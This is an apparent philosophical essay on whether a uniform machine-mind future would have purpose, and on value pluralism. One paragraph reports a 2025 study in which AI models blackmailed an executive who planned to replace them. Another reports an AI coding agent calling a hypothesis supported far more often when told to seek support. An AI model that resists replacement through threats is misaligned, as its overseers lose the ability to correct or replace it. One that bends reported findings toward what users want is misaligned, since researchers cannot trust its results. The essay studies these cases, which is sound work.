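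Hoel infers that the operation had split one stream of consciousness into two. If a surgeon could restore the bundle little by little, the two streams should eventually become one again. The same should happen if your brain were wired to another person's with more and more connections. He adds that you are already a kind of group mind, made of neurons that have no consciousness of their own, so the members of a larger group mind might have none either. As a young man, Hoel admired the Jesuit scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who hoped that humanity would grow into a global brain and fill the universe with consciousness. He now thinks such a merger could amount to "the murder of billions".

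Not everyone accepts the first step. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients who could report a shape anywhere in their field of vision, in words or with either hand, but could not compare shapes on opposite sides of it. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but left them with one consciousness. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects structures deep in their brains. One twin seems to taste what the other is eating. But Krista liked ketchup as a small child and Tatiana didn't, and nobody who meets them doubts that there are two of them. So two minds can share a good deal without becoming one, and nobody knows how much more they would have to share to merge.

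If machines have no experiences, merging them only reorganises software. If they do, merging them might leave a single subject where there had been a billion, each with its own sense that something matters. That subject might feel a deeper purpose than any of the others had, but it would be odd to say that the others had gained, since they would no longer exist.

### Wants that need company

In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the science writer John Horgan notes that artificial minds in films tend to want power (*The Terminator*), freedom (*Ex Machina*) or love (*Her*). He calls these social goals. If all the machines merged into one mind, it would have nobody to dominate, escape from or love, so these goals would become irrelevant. Horgan asks what it would do to pass the time.

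Aristotle made the same point about the gods in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says it would be absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits, and he asks who they would be generous to.

Many wants don't depend on having company. Before he met Friday, Robinson Crusoe wanted food, shelter and a way to tell what day it was. A solitary machine would likewise have to deal with asteroids and failing equipment, and it might want power over them even if there was nobody to rule. It could also want to understand things or make them. Horgan guesses that the merged mind would wonder where it came from, an idea he admits was inspired by drugs, and he never concludes that it would want nothing.

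Horgan's argument also applies only to a single agent that is alone. A billion copies with separate histories could still quarrel and make friends, and even a single machine could love people or whales if any were still alive. Horgan does identify a real but limited loss, since a mind that had absorbed everyone else would have given up friendship permanently.

### Running out of questions

Curiosity seems to be the best remaining source of purpose for a uniform machine mind, but a sufficiently powerful mind might answer every question and then have nothing left to do.

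The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that this would never happen. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) was replying to his colleague Steven Weinberg, who had written, "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." Dyson calculated whether intelligent life could go on for ever in a universe that kept expanding and cooling. He assumed that living things could adapt to the cold by running more slowly, and that each thought would use less energy as the temperature fell. An endless series of thoughts can then use a finite amount of energy. For example, if every thought used half as much energy as the one before, all of them together would use only twice as much as the first.

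A mind with endless time would also need endless things to learn, and here Dyson appealed to a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of axioms and deduction rules about whole numbers that is precise enough for a computer to check any proof, covers basic arithmetic, and never leads to a contradiction. In every such system, some truths about whole numbers have no proof.

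Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that claims about what the system can prove become claims about numbers, which the system itself can express. He then constructed a sentence, D, that is true exactly when D has no proof in the system. If D had a proof, the system could verify that the proof exists, which would prove the opposite of D and create a contradiction. D therefore has no proof, which makes it true. D can be added as a new axiom, but the larger system will have an unprovable truth of its own, and so on without end.

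Dyson hoped that physics was inexhaustible in the same way and that "there will always be new things happening". He later argued that it must be, because the laws of physics include the rules of arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in July 2004. Feferman agreed that if you wrote the laws of physics as axioms, some statements about whole numbers would be undecidable, but he argued that the axioms could still give a complete account of mass or electric charge. Dyson accepted the correction.

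McCarthy (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, uses the example of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway whose squares switch on and off according to one short rule. Some patterns on the grid can compute anything a computer can, and can copy themselves. Physicists made of such patterns could discover the rule, which would complete their fundamental physics, but their mathematics would still be as endless as ours.

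So a machine mind could run out of physics but not of mathematics, though the remaining mathematics might not be worth its time. Feferman (2006), in *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems*, observes that D was "just contrived to do the job" and has no mathematical interest of its own. At that time, no problem about whole numbers that mathematicians had already cared about had turned out to be unprovable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as one whose status was unknown, and it is still unproved. In his letter, Feferman had offered Dyson a better reason for optimism. Any useful set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and at any moment people have proved only finitely many. Finding good ones takes ingenuity, even when no new axiom is needed.

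A calculation shows how little the size of the task matters. Suppose a mind can answer a billion yes-or-no questions a second, each about a different string of ones and zeros. There are 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion, so it would finish in about 18 minutes. Every extra bit doubles the number of strings. Strings of 90 bits would take it about 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe, and a mind a thousand times as fast would still need 39 million years.

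Neither figure shows whether the task is worth doing. The question each time might be whether the string ends in a one. Anybody who understands that question can already see how to answer it in every case, so 39 billion years of answers would add nothing. Mathematicians have worked for more than 160 years on the Riemann hypothesis, which is a single yes-or-no question. The number of questions a mind has left therefore doesn't determine whether it has a reason to ask them, and three could be enough to absorb it thoroughly.

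In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which weakens Dyson's physical argument. If the acceleration continues, the temperature can't fall below a certain floor, so the energy needed for each thought can't keep falling, and even a very efficient mind will eventually have its last thought. But this shouldn't trouble anyone who thinks that people have purposes now. A person who dies with a garden half planted still had a reason to plant it, and stopping after a trillion years wouldn't deprive a machine of purpose either.

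### Nothing to lose

Another argument is that a machine can't have purposes of its own because nothing is at stake for it. The philosopher Hans Jonas laid the groundwork in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, a living thing lasts only by replacing its matter, so it must keep eating and breathing or cease to exist. Jonas thought that this was how purpose entered the world, because an organism that survives only through its own activity has to care whether it survives. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship corrects its course as a hunting animal does, but the purpose belongs to the crew that fired it, and nothing is at stake for the torpedo if it misses.

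The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same feature of life more technically, calling it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together. At first they denied that this gave living things any purpose. Varela changed his mind late in life and sided with Jonas in an essay with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death. On this view, sugar is food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that need it.

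In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a language model can acquire preferences from its training but has no inherent values or feelings. The model doesn't make its own parts. It produces answers for other people, in pursuit of goals that other people supplied. If the electricity failed, Heylighen writes, the model would simply stop and would do nothing to get the power back. The data centre's staff are the ones who worry about the power supply.

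This describes a chatbot quite well, but a machine mind in control of the future would have no people to maintain it. To keep running, it would have to operate its own power stations, mine its own metals and replace its own worn-out chips. At the scale of a civilisation, that looks a good deal like self-production, so the argument applies better to present systems than to the mind it was supposed to rule out.

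Even present AI systems sometimes behave as if they had something to lose. In 2025 Anthropic researchers placed AI models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and many of the models tried to blackmail him with evidence of an affair. They may only have been acting out a plot familiar from fiction. Bostrom would also say that they needn't have valued survival for its own sake, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to survive so that it can pursue that goal. Jonas's view is nearly the reverse, that living things have goals because they must survive.

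Jonas could accept all this and still deny that the machine cared. His argument is about felt purpose, and it conflates the claim that caring first arose in creatures that had to keep themselves alive, which is very plausible, with the claim that only such creatures can care about anything. People now care about much more than their own survival. A dying composer may spend her last month finishing a quartet, and parents will give up their lives for a child. If caring can extend so far beyond survival, it might also have another origin. But these examples all involve living creatures, and there is no clear example of caring without metabolism, so the question remains open.

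Self-maintenance matters less to whether a purpose is justified. If malaria is worth curing, that is true whether or not the machine curing it has anything to lose.

### Boredom

Bernard Williams's essay on immortality discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play whose father, a court physician, gives her an elixir of life. She has reasons to live for her first few decades, then gradually runs out of them over the next three centuries. Williams thought her trouble was more than bad luck or a gloomy temperament.

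Williams began by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive. If I'm going to be here tomorrow, I would rather not have toothache, but avoiding toothache is no reason to be here. Others, such as wanting to see a daughter grow up or to finish a book, give a person a reason to go on living. He called these categorical desires. An immortal needs a supply of them that never runs out, and Williams saw two ways this could fail. If her character stays the same, everything that could mean much to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, it becomes unclear why she should look forward to the life of the stranger she turns into.

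A machine mind that lasted for billions of years would seem to face the same choice of keeping its goals until they went stale or replacing them and becoming something else. Being the only mind would make matters worse, because nobody else could surprise it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that advanced AI would kill us all, argue that an AI with a trivial goal would not, by default, get bored and drop it as a human might. *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the book's website, discusses an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes. They write that by default this AI "won't experience 'boredom'", because boredom comes from human biology and ancestry. An AI that did get bored would probably not be bored by the things that bore us.

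This seems right about the feeling of boredom. But boredom also pushes people to try a new approach when the old one has stopped teaching them anything, and an intelligent machine would need something else to do that. A cube-making machine could work out how much effort to spend looking for better methods, search hard at first, and search less as the improvements got smaller. Once it had found the best method, it could keep using that method for ever.

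An essay in Scientific American argues the opposite, that smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to get bored and that we should worry about what they will do then. Researchers have built something like boredom into learning programs by rewarding them for encountering things they can't predict. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues had such a program explore a maze. It did well until they added a television and let the program change channels at random. Then it stayed in front of the screen, because it could never predict the next picture. The program sought novelty, but this was hardly the boredom Elina Makropulos felt when she grew weary of men and opera.

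A machine that could not get bored would escape Elina Makropulos's fate. But if the gods had made Sisyphus unable to get bored, he would still be pushing his stone. Williams supposed that boredom is a sign that we have used up what was worthwhile for us in a way of life. Without boredom, the machine would keep going with the same energy whether or not anything worthwhile was left.

### A mind that wants paperclips

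The arguments so far try to show that a uniform mind would lack purpose, but Bostrom's best-known thought experiment suggests that it could have far too much. He imagined an AI whose only final goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which was clever enough to turn everything within its reach into paperclips, including us. Its makers may have wanted only a few boxes to sell, but the AI would keep making paperclips even when nobody was left to use them.

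The example rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as for curing cancer. He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

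Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving goals, which is his answer to the objection that nobody truly intelligent would devote a universe to paperclips. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his agonies to fall on Tuesdays. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly without grasping them. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

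Heylighen thinks that Bostrom has separated things that can't be separated. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who plans faces far too many possibilities to examine. In chess, with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe.
2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of them and notice the few that are relevant.
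3. Values do this filtering. Pain, hunger and curiosity each pick out different things that deserve attention.
4. The world is too varied for one value to do the job, so an intelligent agent needs many, and they must be able to overrule one another.

Heylighen regards people's inconsistent goals as a strength. A hungry person eats freely and remembers the diet later, and a walker enjoying the woods becomes afraid when a twig cracks. He argues that no single goal could have prepared the walker for whatever broke the twig. He expects a machine with only one aim to be inflexible and therefore not very intelligent. He also expects it to be overwhelmed by planning. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, then all the ways its remedies might interfere with one another.

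Heylighen's own example of chess counts against him, however. Chess programs have one goal, winning, and they have been better than any human for decades without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, guided only by the results. Filtering is certainly necessary, but a filter can consist of learned hunches about what serves a single goal. These hunches may conflict, as when a player wants to attack but worries about her king, even though everything she does is for the sake of winning. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, a distinction he draws elsewhere. That is a good reason to expect the paperclip maximizer's task to be harder than chess, but it doesn't show that the task would require a second final goal. The machine also wouldn't have to foresee every nesting bird, just as factory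 managers don't have to.

Heylighen is more persuasive about the machines companies actually build. A language model learns facts and values together from human writing, and he points out that one asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would not propose people as a raw material. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a simple goal would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. Training on human text has made a rough version of those values easier to give than Bostrom expected, though nobody knows how well they would survive later training that rewarded a single result. So Heylighen may be right that an AI devoted to one simple goal is unlikely, though Bostrom is right that it is possible.

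If Heylighen were right about both, a uniform machine mind would have to be much less uniform inside than it looked from outside. It would be one agent with many competing concerns, rather like a person.

If a paperclip maximizer is possible, a uniform mind can have purpose in at least one sense. It would pursue its goal of making paperclips more steadily than all but a few people have ever pursued anything. It would always know what to do next and would never stop to ask what the point was. But its goal would not be worth having. Critics who call such a mind purposeless usually mean this, and "pointless" would be a better word because the mind does have an aim.

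### A god and an artist

According to Aristotle, a mind with nothing left to accomplish need not be pointless. In the *Metaphysics* he describes a god who needs nothing and makes nothing. He reasons that the best activity is thinking, and that the best thinking is about the best thing there is. Since the god is that thing, it thinks about itself forever.

Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of activity answers part of the worry about finishing everything. Building a house is incomplete until the house is done, and then it is over. Seeing is complete at every moment, and someone who has seen a view can go on looking at it. If understanding is like seeing, a mind that had answered every question would have no projects left, but it could still do something valuable for its own sake by continuing to understand the answers, as people do when they go back to a proof they know by heart.

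But the value of contemplation depends greatly on its object. Aristotle's god is worth contemplating because it is perfect. A machine that had turned the galaxy into paperclips and then contemplated itself would have a less worthy object, because it would be contemplating the mind that had done this.

Horgan summarises the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea as a cosmic mind that becomes an artist and makes whole universes, and contrasts it with Dyson's guess that such a mind would be a scientist. In Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), however, the minds of many worlds merge into a cosmic mind that is itself the creation of a separate artist. For a moment it glimpses this maker, who has produced one universe after another, learning from each and growing dissatisfied with it before starting the next. The early ones are toys, and one has no space and is inhabited by patterns of sound. The cosmic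 mind longs for its maker's love and finds that the maker is studying it as an artist studies a finished work.

The Star Maker, the creator in Olaf Stapledon's novel of that name, is a counterexample to most of the arguments against a uniform mind. He can't run out of things to do, since he makes the next one himself, and he discovers what he wants by trying to make it, as Collingwood thought artists do. But his universes are full of creatures who suffer, and they might fairly ask whether his artistic development justified it. He also gives up his solitude to get his material, since the most interesting things he makes are other minds with purposes he doesn't share.

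The kinds of uniformity therefore differ most in what they allow besides the main aim. The table compares them on each of the four senses of purpose.

| | Assigned purpose | Pursued purpose | Felt purpose | Justified purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Whatever its makers built it for, even if they are gone and it now does something else | Yes, and possibly a relentless one | Only if it has experiences, and then in one subject at most | Depends on the aim; friendship is impossible unless it spares or creates other minds |
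| **Many copies of one** | Can differ from copy to copy, as with two lawyers in the same case | The same at first, but histories can pull copies apart, and copies that each want something for themselves will compete | Only if they have experiences; perhaps one subject per copy, and fewer if they merge | Depends on the aim; copies with separate lives could also matter to one another |
| **Many agents with the same aims** | Can differ, since different makers may have built them for different jobs | Shared, though the agents may disagree about methods | Only if they have experiences; different designs might feel differently about the same aim | Depends on the aim, which is no more worthwhile because everyone shares it |

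## Why a plural human future might be better than a uniform one

A single machine agent in control of the future could have an excellent aim. For example, it might devote itself to mathematics and do it better than anyone ever has. Someone could agree that this was worth doing and still prefer a world of people who farm, pray, play in string quartets and argue about football, because mathematics is only one good thing among many.

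### Goods that nobody can have all at once

The person with this preference is probably a value pluralist, someone who thinks there are many real goods that cannot all be combined or ranked on one scale. The best-known defender of this view was Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, who argued against what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, a monist believes that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are consistent with one another. If that holds for questions about how to live, a perfect society is possible, and anyone who objects to it is mistaken.

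Berlin thought ordinary life showed otherwise. A judge who is merciful to a thief gives up some justice. Nobody can be both a hermit and a devoted parent, and choosing one life does not mean misunderstanding the other. Berlin also denied that there was any "common currency" for comparing mercy with justice, or any rule that always puts one first.

The philosopher John Gray took Berlin to mean that we can't compare values at all when they have no exact common measure. Derek Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, replied that we can still compare them roughly. Two artists may be roughly equal without being exactly equal. Most people are sure that Tolstoy was a greater artist than whoever wrote the tune their washing machine plays, although novels and tunes can't be measured on the same scale.

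Relativists also recognise many values, but they think a value is valid only for people whose culture accepts it. Berlin believed that all peoples share a basic sense of good and evil, and that we can understand the values of cultures unlike our own well enough to criticise them. Late in life he wrote that he could understand people who worship trees as symbols of fertility, but not people who worship them only because they are wood.

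Pluralism is also different from tolerance, because people tolerate what they disapprove of. A bishop who thinks atheists are simply wrong may tolerate them, while a pluralist bishop would think that some atheists' lives contain goods missing from his own. Pluralists want variety because they want more goods, and no single way of life contains them all. They don't have to value variety as such. Anyone who did would have some reason to welcome the first cult that tortured children, because it would add variety.

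### Experiments, communities and a conversation

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for letting people live differently because fallible people need to hear different opinions to find out which are true, and need "experiments of living" to find out which lives are good. The second reason might not last, since nobody would need to try these experiments if a machine could predict how every one would turn out.

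Mill's other reason would still hold if such a machine existed, because he thought choosing one's own way of life was part of living well. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, even though he considered the people of his day poor specimens of what humans could become.

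Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that introduced the experience machine, with a proposal for utopia. He listed Buddha, Frank Sinatra, the anarchist Emma Goldman, the reader's parents and many others, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people can set up communities, and join and leave them freely, but can't force them on others. A strict religious commune could exist near a nudist colony. Nozick also doubted that anyone could design the best community in advance, and expected people to do better by trying many and abandoning the failures.

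Leaving a community is hard for someone who would lose her family by going, and children never chose their community. Pluralists also worry that free choice may not keep communities different. If one community offered every comfort and the best machine companions, people might move there one at a time until the others had too few members to continue. Nozick could hardly object, since nobody was forced to move, but a pluralist would think the world had lost something.

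The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott was interested in variety within a single civilisation, and even within a single person. In "The Voice of Poetry in the Conversation of Mankind" (1959), he described science, practical life and poetry (by which he meant all the arts) as voices in a conversation. When a storm is coming, a farmer wonders whether it will flatten the barley, a meteorologist measures the pressure, and a poet may just look at it, without wanting anything from it or asking what caused it. Oakeshott thought that none of these voices should dominate, and that the conversation wasn't supposed to reach a conclusion. He complained that practical and scientific talk had nearly drowned out everything else.

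These voices are close to modes of experience, and Oakeshott's complaint suggests how a society could lose one without anybody banning it. But his views fit awkwardly with Berlin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a kind of pluralist but notes that he seems to have blamed conflicts of values on too much reflection about ethics, and to have hoped that habit could overcome them.

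### The argument from plural goods

These ideas support an argument against a uniform machine future:

1. Many real goods cannot be combined in one life or one system.
2. Any single design for the future therefore leaves some of them out.
3. People and cultures that differ from one another realize more of these goods between them.
4. A uniform machine future would realize fewer.

So a plural human future would be better, if the two were otherwise equally good.

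A single system may not have the limits of a single life. One agent might look after ten thousand human cultures, and its world would then contain both hermits and large families. But even if its makers had trained it to respect many values, people would live in each culture only as long as the agent allowed it, so they would lack self-government. The argument for plurality works better against machines that fill the future with their own activity, whether as one agent, as copies, or as different agents with the same aims.

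This argument for a plural future also assumes that having some of several different goods is better than having a lot of one. Suppose 100 people can either all live one way or split equally among four. The better choice depends on how the value of a way of life grows with the number of people living it.

| Value of each way of life | 100 people in one way | 25 people in each of four ways |
|---|---|---|
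| Square root of the number of people | 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| In proportion to the number | 100 | 4 × 25 = 100 |
| Square of the number | 10,000 | 4 × 625 = 2,500 |

Variety gives a higher total only in the first row, where returns diminish, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Even an inferior way of life can then be worth keeping. If one way is twice as good as another, putting all 100 people in the better one gives 2 × √100 = 20, but putting 80 there and 20 in the other gives 2 × √80 + √20, or about 22.4.

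The square root can't be right for very small numbers, though. It gives the highest total, 100, to a hundred ways of life with one person in each, and a language with one speaker is of little use as a language. A way of life probably needs a certain number of people before each extra person adds less than the last.

Some kinds of value plausibly have diminishing returns. Losing the last thousand speakers of a language would end its jokes and songs, while a thousand speakers more or fewer would make no difference to English. Mill's experiments in living follow the same pattern, since the thousandth trial of a way of life teaches people less than the first. But happiness doesn't seem to work this way. The eight-billionth person's toothache hurts as much as anyone else's, and her wedding is no less happy for being like millions of others. A pluralist therefore has to say that a way of life has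 some value beyond its worth to each person who lives it, and anyone who thinks all value lies in how individuals fare will disagree.

Nozick's argument relies on people being different, so it does not depend on whether returns diminish. If Buddha would be miserable in Las Vegas and Sinatra would be miserable in a monastery, a world with both places is better for each of them. But the argument supports variety only where minds already differ. Whoever builds machine minds can make them all alike and suited to a single way of life, and none of them would be miserable.

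Another difficulty is that a uniform future could outweigh a plural one by containing far more lives. If the value of a way of life grows with the square root of the number of people living it, N people spread evenly over k ways of life have a total value of √(kN), the same as kN lives lived in one way. People speak roughly 7,000 languages. If eight billion people were divided equally among 7,000 ways of life, a uniform machine future would need 56 trillion lives to match them. Hendrycks's example of a world with added AIs had a hundred trillion. A pluralist can rule out being outweighed in this way only if the value of each way of life levels off completely, so that no number of lives lived in one way could make up for losing all the others.

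Adding the values up also assumes that they can be measured on one scale, which Berlin denied. Parfit's rough comparisons help in some cases. If two futures contain science of about the same quality and only one also has friendship and music, a pluralist can call that one better without putting these values on one scale. But if the machine future had a million times as much science, a rough comparison might give no answer. That would disappoint humanists, and it would be worse for successionists who are confident that the machine future would be better.

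### Whether machines could be more varied than people

A successionist could accept everything Berlin said and use it against humanists. People all have similar brains, start as babies, get hungry and die, while machines could differ from one another far more. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* distinguishes "Close AIs", which would think more or less as we do, from "Far AIs", whose thinking we couldn't understand. The essay suggests putting some machines on the Moon or at the bottom of ocean trenches, giving them problems about dust or water pressure, and leaving them to form their own concepts. It argues that if they arrived at the same mathematics as ours, this would be evidence that people didn't simply invent mathematics for their own convenience.

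How different such machines became might depend on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who see intelligence as a single capacity with those who see it as many abilities suited to different surroundings. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far it has walked and in which direction. This works on featureless sand but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. If intelligence generally depends on surroundings in this way, there would be a reason for machines in different places to stay different. If it is one capacity, they might come to think more alike as they improved, though Bostrom would say they could still have different goals.

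Pluralism alone gives a reason not to replace people with machines, because a galaxy of people and varied machines would contain more kinds of good than one with only the machines. But it gives no reason to prefer people to machines. Many humanists want a stronger defense, because this one treats human life as just one good among very many.

But machines that differ greatly from one another needn't realise a great variety of goods. A machine that makes titanium cubes only because they are titanium cubes is like Berlin's worshippers of wood. A thousand such machines, each with its own favourite shape, might have less in common than any two humans and still do nothing worth doing. We might also fail to recognise real goods, as the *Australopithecus* tribe would have failed to recognise poetry. So a successionist who argues that machines would realise more goods because they could differ more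 has to say what some of those goods are.

### War, cruelty and pointless variety

Erik Hoel, who wants the future to stay human, admits that it would still include war and cruelty. People have often killed each other over differences in values, and a single machine order might end that. But diversity may cause less violence than the history of religious wars suggests. In a 2003 study of civil wars from 1945 to 1999, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin reported that ethnically and religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than less diverse countries with similar incomes. Poverty and weak governments were better predictors.

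Berlin didn't think pluralists had to tolerate cruelty. "The first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering," he wrote, and he could consistently have welcomed a machine that prevented massacres and otherwise left people alone. Choosing between a plural world with an occasional genocide and a uniform world at peace would be harder. Peace is one of the goods pluralists value, and the victims of a massacre lose all the others too. A pluralist who always chose the plural world would be ranking variety above every other good, which is a kind of monism.

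Some variety is harmless but worthless. Nobody benefits from having six incompatible kinds of phone charger, and if thirty pupils give thirty different answers to a sum, at most one is right. In research, the value of variety depends on what varies. When 73 teams of social scientists analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Using different methods was useful because it showed how much the answer depended on the method, but the conflicting answers were a problem because the teams were all asking about the same facts.

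In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave this task to two AI agents, twenty times each. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as human teams did, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. These results should reassure anyone who feared that AI would make every analysis the same. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed.

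### Whether AI is already reducing variety

Homogenization is a measured fall in the variety of what people or machines think, write or make. Long before AI, Mill complained in 1859 that people now "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that language models could standardise how people reason as well as how they write.

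The argument from plural goods is about ways of life, but most of the evidence is about short pieces of writing. Researchers usually have a program turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists to score each pair of texts, with unrelated texts scoring near 0 and almost identical ones near 1.

In the best-known early experiment, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024). Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had had help, rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained most.

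But the stories by people with access to AI were also more like one another. Their similarity scores were less than one point higher on a 100-point scale, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only about eight points, so the difference was roughly a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pooled studies of people working with AI, also found a large fall in variety, but only six of its 127 results measured variety.

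People's writing could become more alike because they all consult the same model, or because different models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 real requests with no single right answer, 50 times per request. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers described time as a river. If models are this similar, people who switch between companies' chatbots may get less variety than they expect.

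Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced one of the main measurements but doubted what it meant. The original study compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

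Rivers also appeared in about 80 per cent of 750 new metaphors they collected from 15 more recent models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out, then set the results aside because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 participants to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked without AI, and the researchers ended the session of anyone who kept switching to another window. When GPT-4o suggested metaphors, people's entries became more alike. When people thought of their own metaphors and GPT-4o only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people working alone,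 though the explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, non-native speakers of English produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers. When AI supplied the ideas, the researchers could no longer detect this difference.

Dong and Yakura also tested whether machines could supply the variety. They gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, and asked for the metaphors such a person might write. Every simulated set was less varied than every human one, and the most varied had about 75 per cent of the variety of people working alone. Making the models choose words more randomly helped a little, but only one model improved much more, and it did so by turning one word in seven into gibberish. None of the three was among the strongest models of December 2026, and one-line metaphors are a narrow test, but this is good evidence that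 a model can't yet imitate a varied population just from details about its members.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed short essays by 247 people. With one AI assistant, the average similarity of their ideas rose slightly, from 0.735 to 0.748. With two assistants in different roles, such as one for imagination and one for structure, it was 0.737, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was inconclusive, so the second assistant may not explain the smaller rise.

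*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's and people's ideas for new products that students could buy for under $50, and found that AI's ideas were less varied. But newer models did better, and variety rose almost to the human level when the researchers changed the instructions or pooled ideas from several companies' models. Asking for more ideas also helped. A thousand AI ideas covered nearly as wide a range as people's, though AI still had difficulty reaching some of the areas that people had explored.

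In some experiments, AI has increased variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues in which people who saw AI's ideas came up with ideas that differed more from one another. In another, by Shiiku and colleagues, networks of AI alone became less varied over time, while mixed networks of people and AI stayed the most varied.

The conflicting results may depend on how much people take from the AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety fell as more people in a population used AI, and *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) linked variety to how much of the AI's text people kept. A few unfamiliar suggestions could well widen a group's range of ideas, even if the same suggestions would narrow it once everyone relied on them.

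AI's measured effect on novelty can also depend on whether researchers look at the average work or the whole collection. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes research on an art platform where AI lowered the novelty of the average piece, but artists who used it made so many more pieces that the total number of novel ones rose. A pluralist should care mainly about the total, as long as people can still find the novel pieces among the rest.

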